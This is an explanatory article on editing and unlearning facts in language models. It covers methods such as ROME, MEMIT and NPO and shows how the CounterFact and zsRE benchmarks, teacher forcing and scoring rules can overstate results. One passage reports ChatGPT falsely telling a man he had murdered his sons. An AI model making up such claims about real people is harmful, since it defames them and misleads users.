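# Static benchmarks for editing and unlearning facts in language models, and what they miss

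## Editing and unlearning facts in a language model, and how the results are tested

A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict how text continues from a very large body of text. For example, a GPT model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. *Knowledge editing* means changing such a fact in a finished model so that it gives a new answer. *Machine unlearning* means removing a fact without replacing it. Researchers test both with benchmarks, which are collections of questions with listed answers. The two most used benchmarks for editing are CounterFact and zsRE.

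### Facts as triples

Work on editing nearly always writes a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model holds a triple by turning the subject and relation into a prompt and checking which object the model predicts. An edit adds a fourth entry, the new object. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the subject (United Kingdom), the relation (prime minister), the old object (Boris Johnson) and the new one (Keir Starmer).

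The notation allows one object per subject and relation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) formally requires this of a batch of edits, so a batch that sets Michael Jordan's sport to baseball cannot also set it to soccer. This restriction suits employers and capital cities better than languages spoken, since a person can speak several.

Triples share people, companies and places, so a set of them forms a network, with the entities as nodes and the relations as links. This is a *knowledge graph*. When astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet, as Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, point out, the revision ran on through textbooks, curricula and related explanations. A small invented graph is enough to show the same thing:

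- F1: (Mara Lindt, works for, Orvel)
- F2: (Orvel, is based in, Graz)
- F3: (Graz, is in, Austria)
- F4: (Mara Lindt, was born in, Porto)
- F5: (Mara Lindt, is chief chemist of, Orvel)
- F6: (Tomas Birk, works for, Orvel)
- F7: (Tessam, is based in, Lyon)
- F8: (Lyon, is in, France)

The eight facts in the list imply others. F1 and F2 together give the city where Lindt's employer is based, and F3 adds the country, though no single triple states either. A question that requires combining facts in this way is a *multi-hop question*.

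### Why anyone wants to change a single fact

The most common reason to edit a model is that the world changes after its training ends. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 Winter Olympics, which has no final medal table in its weights. Retraining would add the table but is too expensive for one fact.

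Other facts were wrong from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The digital rights group noyb, which helped him complain, says in its statement *AI hallucinations* that the answer breaks the rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data must be accurate. The group also says that OpenAI responded to an earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, by saying it could not correct the data. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the Holmen complaint was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission by October 2026.

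People who ask for a correction to what an AI says about them mostly get a block on the answer. In the Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, a reputation manager describes OpenAI's privacy portal as suppressing answers about a person without correcting the underlying material. Feedback forms elsewhere often stop only one phrasing, so a new prompt can bring back a similar claim.

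A model should withhold some information even when it is correct. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists memorised social security numbers, text from copyrighted books, and help with the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon. The GDPR and California's privacy law also let people ask for their data to be deleted. Work on these cases is called unlearning because the aim is to remove information, not replace it. Neither editing nor unlearning fits Holmen's case well, because there is no true conviction to replace the false one and, since the story was fabricated, there was presumably no training document to delete.

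### Methods that rewrite the weights

The best-known editing methods find the weights that hold a fact and change them. They treat a transformer's feed-forward layers as memories of keys and values. Each layer receives a key, a vector *k* that encodes a subject, and multiplies it by a matrix *W*. The product is the value, a vector *v* that encodes what the model has stored about that subject.

To choose where to edit, ROME, the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, runs the model on a factual prompt, runs it again with noise on the subject's name so that it answers wrongly, and then restores internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. To make an edit, ROME takes the key for that subject and searches for a value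 that makes the model predict the new object. It then adds a change to *W* that maps the key exactly to the new value and alters the other stored pairs as little as possible.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends this to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective. ROME makes the new pair a hard constraint, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error on the new pairs, so it can solve for a whole batch in one step.

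Both methods balance storing the new facts against preserving the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this tradeoff by removing every component of the weight change that would alter the layer's output for the facts to keep. In linear algebra terms, it projects the change onto the null space of those facts' keys. Those outputs are mathematically guaranteed to stay the same, but the guarantee is looser in practice because the keys come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples and the implementation treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

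Other methods train a second network to predict the weight change needed for an edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) classifies these separately because they learn how to edit and do not first locate the fact.

### Edits outside the weights, and edits in the prompt

Another approach leaves the model's original weights unchanged and stores the edits separately. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which has three parts: a memory that holds the edits as text, a classifier that estimates whether a question falls under one of them, and a small "counterfactual" model that answers if it does. If the classifier puts the probability below one half, the original model answers. *MEMOIR* (2025) places the memory inside the network, as an extra layer alongside an existing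 one. Each edit writes to its own subset of the layer's columns, and the input determines which columns become active.

An edit can also go into the prompt. In the basic form described in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), text stating the new fact goes before the question, and the edit succeeds if the model answers with the new object. Wang and colleagues use three kinds of demonstration in that text. A *copy* example states the new fact outright (the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17), an *update* example rephrases it, and a *retain* example states a neighbouring fact that should not change, such as which iPad is newest. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since retrieval supplements the model's knowledge, while an editing prompt has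 to override one fact the model has learned and leave neighbouring facts unchanged.

All of these methods leave the old fact in the original weights, so anyone who uses the model without the memory or the prompt gets the old answer. That hardly matters when the fact is the name of a former prime minister, but it matters a good deal when it is someone's social security number.

### Unlearning by further training

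Unlearning starts from a *forget set*, the items the model should no longer answer, and a *retain set*, the items it should answer as before. Zhang and colleagues define success by comparison with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Such retraining usually takes too much compute, so most methods fine-tune the existing model, meaning that they briefly continue its training with a different goal.

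The simplest method is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable instead of more. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so the procedure keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this ruins the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, NPO (negative preference optimization), minimises a quantity proportional to log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), where *p* is the current probability of a forget-set answer, *p*₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a positive setting. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and its effect on the weights shrinks as *p* becomes small. Many methods add a *retain loss*, which is ordinary training on the retain set.

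People loosely call several related operations unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish unlearning from *data deletion*, which removes a source record but does not by itself change what a model has learned from it, and from *suppression*, which blocks an output while the information may remain recoverable. The privacy portal described above would count as suppression. They count an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association. They also point out that a request to forget may not correspond to any known part of the training data, since a fact can derive from records that nobody has identified. This is probably the normal case for a single fact such as F1.

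### The common objective

Most methods that alter the weights pursue the same two aims: make the chosen facts come out as desired, and leave the rest as it was. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write this for editing as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{change}} L_1\big(f_\theta(q_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{keep}} L_2\big(f_\theta(q_j),\,y_j\big)\right)$$

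Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the model, *q* is a question and *y* is the answer it should get. The first sum is the loss on the facts to change, which is large while the model still fails to give the new answers. The second is the loss on the facts to keep, which grows as the model drifts from its earlier answers. The number λ sets how much the second sum counts relative to the first. Because the answers in the second sum come from the unedited model, any mistakes it made on unrelated matters are also treated as answers to keep.

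For unlearning, the first sum is over the forget set and the second is over the retain set. Luo and colleagues use a single formula of this kind for both editing and unlearning.

A question that appears in neither sum has no direct influence on the result. Suppose the change list holds F1 with Tessam as the new employer, and the keep list is a random sample from Wikipedia. No term in the formula then directly pushes the model to change its answer for the city of Lindt's employer from Graz to Lyon. The answer may still change if the model derives the city from the employer each time.

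### Records, probes and scores

An editing benchmark consists of *records*, each containing one edit and its test questions. The tester puts each question, called a *probe*, to the model before and after the intervention and compares the answers. A zsRE record in the ROME paper has one factual statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. Each of the 21,919 CounterFact records has a false statement to insert, two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three prompts that start a longer text.

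In the invented graph, a CounterFact-style record for F1 would contain the prompt "Mara Lindt works for", with Tessam as the new object and Orvel as the old one. A paraphrase might be "Mara Lindt's employer is". The neighbouring subject would be Tomas Birk, because he shares the old object, Orvel, which is still the right answer for him.

A *score* is usually the share of probes of one kind that the model passes, though CounterFact and zsRE differ in what counts as a pass. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three properties that editing research has traditionally scored: success on the original prompt (*efficacy*, or reliability), success on paraphrases (*generalisation*), and stability on unrelated prompts (*specificity*, or locality). Ren and colleagues add a fourth, success on questions that require reasoning from the new fact (*portability*), and note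 that many studies leave it out.

A benchmark is *static* when its items form a fixed list, the tester scores each item separately, and nobody renews the list as models and the world change. A fixed list lets researchers compare a method from this year with one from 2022. Luo and colleagues criticize existing lists for testing isolated facts and ignoring what an update does to related ones.

### The two interventions on the invented graph

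The edit replaces Orvel with Tessam in F1. To say what else should follow, it helps to have the notion of an edit's *scope*, which Mitchell and colleagues define as all the inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Scope takes in rephrasings of the edited question and also facts that follow from it logically. Assume that a person has one employer at a time and that a company's chief chemist works for that company. The answers should then be these:

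| Fact or question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Lindt's employer | Orvel | Tessam |
| F5: Lindt is Orvel's chief chemist | true | false |
| City where Lindt's employer is based | Graz | Lyon |
| Country where Lindt's employer is based | Austria | France |
| Lindt and Birk work for the same company | true | false |
| F2, F3, F4, F6, F7, F8 | true | true |

F5 and the three rows below it are *dependent facts*, and updating them is called *propagation*. The edit makes F5 false but, unlike with the other three, doesn't supply a replacement. The graph doesn't give Lindt's position at Tessam or her successor at Orvel, so any answer a model gives for either is made up. The edit leaves other facts unchanged, including Orvel's location in Graz. Among these, F4 shares the edit's subject, and F6 shares its relation and old object, so they are better tests of unintended damage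 than a fact about an unrelated river.

The second intervention unlearns F1, so that the model no longer gives Orvel as Lindt's employer. If the forget set contains only F1, the other seven facts, including F5, go into the retain set. But F5, that Lindt is Orvel's chief chemist, implies F1, so anyone who learns it from the model also learns where she works. Retraining from scratch on everything except F1 would not solve this, because F5 would still be in the training data. The retrained model would satisfy Zhang and colleagues' definition of successful unlearning while still containing the information needed to name her employer.

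## What CounterFact and zsRE measure

Record 0 of CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A version of the dataset on Hugging Face, *counterfact tracing*, lists the relation and objects with their Wikidata codes: P103 for mother tongue, Q150 for French and Q1860 for English.

### One record, taken apart

The edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and a successful edit makes the model continue with "English". Two paraphrases then ask for the same fact in other words. One ends "Danielle Darrieux, a native" and the other "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". An unrelated sentence comes before each, such as "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies", so the edit also has to hold when other text precedes her name. (The second paraphrase is loose, since a native speaker of French may well speak English too.)

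The ten neighbourhood prompts ask for the mother tongue of other native French speakers, for whom the answer should stay French. Michel Denisot, who has his own CounterFact record, would qualify. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because a model represents them similarly to the subject, so an edit is more likely to change its answers about them by accident.

A CounterFact record also has prompts that the model continues into a longer text. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which still uses both datasets, prints two from a record that changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. One is "People in Lyon's twin city speak the language of". A good continuation needs a fact about Manila, so prompts like this are the only ones in CounterFact that come close to testing a dependent fact. But the score only measures how closely the words in the model's text match those in Wikipedia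 articles about subjects that really do have the new object.

Meng and colleagues built the records mostly with code. They took the triples and hand-written sentence templates from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts. They chose each new object from those ParaRel lists for the same relation, so a language replaces a language and a city replaces a city. They found the neighbours by querying Wikidata.

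| Item | Total | Per record |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 21,919 | 1 |
| Subjects | 20,391 | 1 |
| Objects | 749 | 1 |
| Paraphrases | 42,876 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood prompts | 82,650 | 10 |
| Prompts that start a longer text | 62,346 | 3 |

The dataset averages 645 records per relation, so it covers only about 34 relations. With ten neighbour prompts per record, its 21,919 records would contain 219,190 different prompts if none were reused. They contain 82,650, so each prompt appears in two or three records on average.

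### What zsRE left untested

The zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) dataset dates from 2017, and researchers adopted it for work on factual knowledge and editing in 2021. A typical record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer, 1958. It also contains an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

All the answers in zsRE are true, so a model may produce them even before editing. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL already scored 22.2% on the answers that the edits were supposed to insert. They cite Hase and colleagues, who had observed that editing benchmarks often use answers the model is already likely to give, which makes editing look easier than it is. CounterFact uses false answers to avoid this problem.

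A second weakness of zsRE is that it draws its unrelated question at random from a very large pool. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after it, whichever of seven editing methods Meng and colleagues used. These scores are too close together to show which method does more damage. CounterFact includes neighbours to make that damage visible.

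### The scores as formulas

CounterFact's scores compare just two probabilities, that of the new object *o*\* and that of the old object *o*ᶜ. For *N* records with edit prompts *p*, the efficacy score (ES) and the efficacy magnitude (EM) are

$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[P(o^{*}_i\mid p_i)>P(o^{c}_i\mid p_i)\big]\qquad\text{EM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P(o^{*}_i\mid p_i)-P(o^{c}_i\mid p_i)\big)$$

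The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The paraphrase score (PS) applies the same test to each record's set *A* of paraphrases. The neighbourhood score (NS) turns the inequality round for its set *B* of neighbourhood prompts, because there the old object should win:

$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a\in A_i}\mathbf{1}\big[P(o^{*}_i\mid a)>P(o^{c}_i\mid a)\big]\qquad\text{NS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{b\in B_i}\mathbf{1}\big[P(o^{c}_i\mid b)>P(o^{*}_i\mid b)\big]$$

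Suppose the edited model gives these invented probabilities for the Darrieux record, cut down to two neighbours:

| Prompt | English | French | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 0.08 | 0.05 | yes |
| First paraphrase | 0.06 | 0.02 | yes |
| Second paraphrase | 0.03 | 0.04 | no |
| First neighbour | 0.10 | 0.55 | yes |
| Second neighbour | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

Then ES is 1, EM is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, and PS and NS are both 1/2. Meng and colleagues combine ES, PS and NS in a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. Here the mean is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 0.6.

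On the edit prompt, English and French together have a probability of only 0.13. If German has 0.20, a model that writes its most probable word answers "German". The edit still counts as a full success on ES, and only the small EM suggests a problem.

The gap is large in practice too. *CollabEdit* (2024), a paper about combining edits from several parties, scores the same edited models both ways. With GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one in 89.56% of records but was the model's top answer in only 58.28%. On paraphrases, the figures were 81.06% and 38.89%. The larger GPT-J had a smaller gap on the edit prompt (99.2% against 91.96%).

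### ROME's results in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME and its rivals on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and on 2,000 records with GPT-J, which has 6 billion. These are small, old models by the standards of 2026. All figures are percentages:

| Model and method | ES | PS | NS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
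| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

On zsRE, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy and plain fine-tuning 99.6%, so the scores barely distinguished the two methods. CounterFact separated them clearly, as Meng and colleagues intended. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about most neighbouring subjects, while fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes learned the edit prompt but often failed on paraphrases.

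The 22.2% in the first row is the share of records in which the unedited model already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one, so a method that did nothing would pass those. It equals GPT-2 XL's baseline on zsRE only by coincidence. On average the true object led by only 4.8 percentage points, which suggests that GPT-2 XL did not strongly favor the true object in many records. After ROME's edits the new object led by 97.9 points, so the leniency of ES made little difference to ROME's result.

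### From a high score to changed knowledge

It is tempting to read a table like this as showing that the model now knows something different. The inference has several steps:

1. The edited model passes nearly all its probes: the edit prompt, two paraphrases and ten neighbours.
2. So it gives the new object whenever someone asks for the fact, and only then.
3. So the new fact has replaced the old one in whatever the model draws on to answer questions.
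4. So its answers about dependent facts follow the new fact as well.

Step 2 generalises from three wordings, and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models may also give the new object when the question negates the fact. The pattern of answers used in step 3 could have causes other than the one inferred. Step 4 requires the further assumption that the model works out dependent facts from the edited one instead of storing them separately.

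A lookup table shows how poorly the scores can support the conclusion. A program could check each prompt before it reaches an unedited model and return "Tessam" if the prompt ends in "Mara Lindt works for", "Mara Lindt's employer is" or "The company that employs Mara Lindt is". Every other prompt would go to the model, which in this example knows all eight original facts.

| Question | In a CounterFact-style record? | Answer given | Correct answer after the edit |
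|---|---|---|---|
| Lindt's employer, in the three stored wordings | yes | Tessam | Tessam |
| Tomas Birk's employer | yes | Orvel | Orvel |
| Is Lindt chief chemist of Orvel? | no | yes | no |
| City where Lindt's employer is based | no | Graz | Lyon |
| Country where Lindt's employer is based | no | Austria | France |
| Do Lindt and Birk work for the same company? | no | yes | no |

The program scores 100% on efficacy, paraphrases and neighbours, but it gets every dependent fact wrong. Step 3 fails along with step 4, because nothing inside the model has changed. The prompts that start a longer text might reveal this, but they don't count toward the combined score.

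CounterFact fills its paraphrases from a fixed stock of templates for each relation, so a longer table could cover the whole stock without access to any particular record. The inference therefore still fails, even though the table was built with the test questions, which an editing method normally doesn't have.

Some real methods also work partly this way. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal state only when a prompt lies within a set distance of stored examples of an edit. It reached 97.0% accuracy on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL. The method computes its answer rather than just retrieving one, but it decides when to step in by using a lookup that tolerates some rewording.

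Scialanga and colleagues found the same gap between scores and propagation in ROME. On GPT-2 XL, ROME reached 99.55% accuracy on CounterFact, but only 38.62% and 16.67% on two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another one. Those questions came from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the implications of edits. Even so, ROME seems to do more than a lookup table would. In one hand-picked example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, and the model then wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which a three-line table could not have produced.

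In the datasets' defense, they were largely not built to test reasoning. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes both as tests of whether a model recalls the edited facts while unrelated facts stay unchanged. Meng and colleagues offer ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and say they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warn that their edits work in only one direction, so changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change the reversed sentence.

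Defending the datasets this way means giving up step 4, which matters most to someone who wants an up-to-date model. It also gives CounterFact slightly too much credit, because Meng and colleagues designed it to distinguish superficial changes in word choice from changes in "underlying factual knowledge". Testing paraphrases and neighbours rules out some superficial changes, but the lookup table passes both tests.

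### Teacher forcing

Even step 1 depends on how the tester gets the model's answer. In ordinary use, a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those it has already written. Many editing papers instead use *teacher forcing*, a technique from training. Liu and colleagues explain that the tester appends the listed answer to the question, runs the model once and reads its prediction at each position in the answer. The model therefore predicts the second token with the correct first token already in place, even if it would have written a different one.

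Suppose that "Tessam" consists of the tokens "Tess" and "am", and that the edited model, when generating freely, still completes "Mara Lindt works for" with "Orvel". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong by predicting "Or", but it is then given "Tess" and easily predicts "am". Counting matching tokens gives it a score of 50%.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) measured how much such habits inflate results. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested six editing methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b), applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Besides zsRE and CounterFact, they used their own benchmark, QAEdit, with 19,249 items from three standard question-answering datasets. They used only the QAEdit questions that the unedited model got wrong.

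"The Mirage of Model Editing" scored every edit in two ways. The customary method gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, truncates the output to the length of the reference answer, and counts matching tokens. The realistic method adds instructions before the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has another language model judge the result. Under the realistic method, average success on the edited questions fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

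These averages hide large differences between methods. ROME and MEMIT still scored between 79.7% and 88.7% on CounterFact under the realistic scoring, on all three models. GRACE, which keeps edits in a codebook keyed to the model's internal states, fell from nearly 100% to about 1%. It behaves rather like a lookup table whose only entry is the edit prompt. On Llama-3-8b, even the customary scoring gave it 100% on CounterFact's edit prompts but 0.8% on the paraphrases, so the paraphrases do at least detect a method that works only on the exact prompt.

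To find the causes, Yang and colleagues varied the settings on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE is another method that stores edits in a separate memory.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| With instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| With free generation, not teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
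| With a language model as judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| With the model deciding when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

For all three methods, scores fell most with the last change, which let the edited models keep writing. Discussions of this paper's topic focus mostly on teacher forcing, which is related because it also fixes the length of the answer. Once the models could keep writing, they often repeated themselves or added something irrelevant or false. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the listed answer, "April 1st", and then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

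The second output contains a factual error. The first seems more like a failure to stop generating, which would annoy a user but is weak evidence of whether the edit worked. The realistic score is therefore a good estimate of how useful an edited model is, but it probably understates how often the model has the new answer available.

### A thousand edits in a row

Because a model in use needs more than one correction, Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence to the same model and tested all of them at the end. Under the realistic scoring, success averaged 9.3% across methods and models. ROME scored 0.1% on each of the three models, and only 3.4% to 11.4% even under the customary scoring.

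Editing also damaged answers to unrelated questions. Specificity averaged 21.3%, including GRACE, which had perfect specificity but learned only about 2% of the edits. A form of fine-tuning retained the most edits, 40.5% on average, but it also failed to preserve most unrelated answers.

Grouping the edits helped only a little. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, fine-tuning did best when it made them one at a time, and no method reached 30% with Llama-3-8b. In a smaller test with five batches of twenty, MEMIT's first batch initially scored well, but its score fell as later batches were added. A static benchmark that resets the model after each record can't detect this decline, however good its questions are.

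### The same edits under three scoring rules

CounterFact and zsRE also define a correct answer differently, and Pohl and colleagues tested whether this changes which method performs best. They took 2,048 records from each dataset and applied the edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in batches of sixteen. They compared MEMIT, LoRA (a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on), and two methods that put edits in the prompt, one using the whole batch and the other using only the four edits that a search ranks closest to the question.

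CounterFact's own rule asks whether the new object beats the old one, or the reverse for neighbours. The rule from zsRE goes through the listed answer and counts the tokens that are the model's top choice. The third rule, which newer benchmarks use, lets the model write freely and searches the text for the listed answer. On CounterFact with GPT-J the three rules gave these results:

| Method | New against old object | Top choice, token by token | Listed answer in free text |
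|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| Whole batch in the prompt | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Four retrieved edits in the prompt | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |

The figures cover all the probes in a record, including those where nothing should change, which is presumably why the unedited model scores 61.4% in the first column. MEMIT ranks first of the four methods under CounterFact's own rule, fourth under the second rule, and third under the last. A paper that reports only the customary score can therefore rank a method first when another reasonable rule would rank it lower.

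The choice of rule also affects zsRE's baseline. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 23.9% across all its zsRE probes when graded token by token, but only 4.9% when it had to write out the answer. Much of the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues found may therefore come from single tokens guessed correctly within longer answers, rather than whole facts the model knew.

Tests that use free generation can also give wrong scores. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The search counted this as a success because "Rome" was the listed answer. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common once the text ran past about 30 tokens. A language model with 32 billion weights judged the examples slightly better than the search did, but the difference may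 not mean much on such a small sample.

### Scoring practice in 2026

Teacher forcing is still used despite this criticism. *KLOD* (2026) describes it as the standard protocol and uses it for the main results. It also reports a free-generation check on 500 records after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, and the main conclusions held up. Two of the competing methods still gave the new object on 53.0% and 56.4% of paraphrases, so editing at this scale no longer has to cause collapse, although the models and questions differ from those in Yang and colleagues' tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure.

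*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) raises the problem that even better scoring of answers can't verify that the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model. Teacher forcing, exact matching and a language model as judge all examine only the output text. The lookup table for Mara Lindt would pass all three, because it outputs only "Tessam".

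## Questions to which the edit should not apply

The lookup table for Mara Lindt outputs "Tessam" too rarely, since it misses every dependent fact. An edit can also fail the other way, by producing "Tessam" in answer to questions that call for something else. A *negative probe* tests for this: it is a question that resembles the edit but should not receive the new answer. After the edit that moves Lindt from Orvel to Tessam, three kinds are worth keeping apart:

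| Kind of probe | Example | Right answer | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | "Mara Lindt does not work for" | Orvel, or any other company except Tessam | Tessam |
| Another relation of the same subject | "Mara Lindt was born in" | Porto | Lyon, or Tessam |
| Unrelated fact | "Tomas Birk works for" | Orvel | Tessam |

A question is "unrelated" to an edit if the edit gives no reason for its answer to change. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are all unrelated in this sense, even when they resemble the edit. Neither CounterFact nor zsRE contains negated questions or pass-or-fail questions about other relations of the edited subject.

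The edit changes the correct answers to a few questions about the same subject, such as whether Mara Lindt is Orvel's chief chemist. It also reverses negated statements about her employer. Before the edit, "Lindt does not work for Tessam" was true and "Lindt does not work for Orvel" was false, but after it the first is false and the second is true. A tester therefore can't use the model's old answers as the answer key.

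### Edits and the word "not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests nine recent methods that locate the relevant weights and rewrite them, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Each method made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of four datasets: a version of CounterFact for many edits at once, zsRE, MQuAKE (a benchmark of multi-hop questions) and Wiki-Counterfact (a further set of counterfactual edits).

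The researchers wrote every edit in a positive and a negated form and did the same with the test prompts. They then counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edit's target, which for Danielle Darrieux is "English". The last column gives the range over the nine methods for CounterFact edits to Llama:

| Statement used for the edit | Test prompt ends in | Is "English" acceptable? | How often the model gave the target |
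|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is English | "is" | yes | 95.6–98.4% |
| Her mother tongue is English | "is not" | no | 66.9–76.7% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | "is not" | yes | 96.0–97.8% |
| Her mother tongue is not English | "is" | no | 75.6–86.4% |

In the bottom row, the edit only rules out English, so the right answer is still "French". Adding "not" to the test prompt after a positive edit made the target only 20 to 31 percentage points less common.

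Results for positive edits on all four datasets vary a good deal more:

| Dataset | Llama, "is" | Llama, "is not" | Qwen, "is" | Qwen, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 65.0–93.5% | 52.2–74.5% |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 62.8–96.5% | 53.2–89.4% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 38.2–72.4% | 25.7–54.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 6.4–61.6% | 2.2–14.8% |

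On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited models rarely gave the target after "not", which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. (The paper's text says these errors are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact than elsewhere, but its table shows the reverse.) Some of the problem remains under a looser measure. On 76% to 81% of the negated Wiki-Counterfact prompts, Llama still gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, so in most cases it presumably wrote neither.

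### Judging the new fact true or false

The same researchers also turned each edit into a statement, asked the edited model whether it was true, and told it to reply only "True" or "False". This tests whether the new fact still has an effect when the answer doesn't contain the edit's target. A model that had merely become more likely to output "English" would do no better on this test. Strictly, this is not a negative probe, because the right answer is "True".

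| Dataset | Llama, share judged true | Qwen, share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 46.1–76.5% | 27.0–37.3% |
| zsRE | 60.0–70.9% | 45.6–55.4% |
| MQuAKE | 16.3–34.2% | 11.9–74.1% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 45.8–65.8% | 12.9–18.8% |

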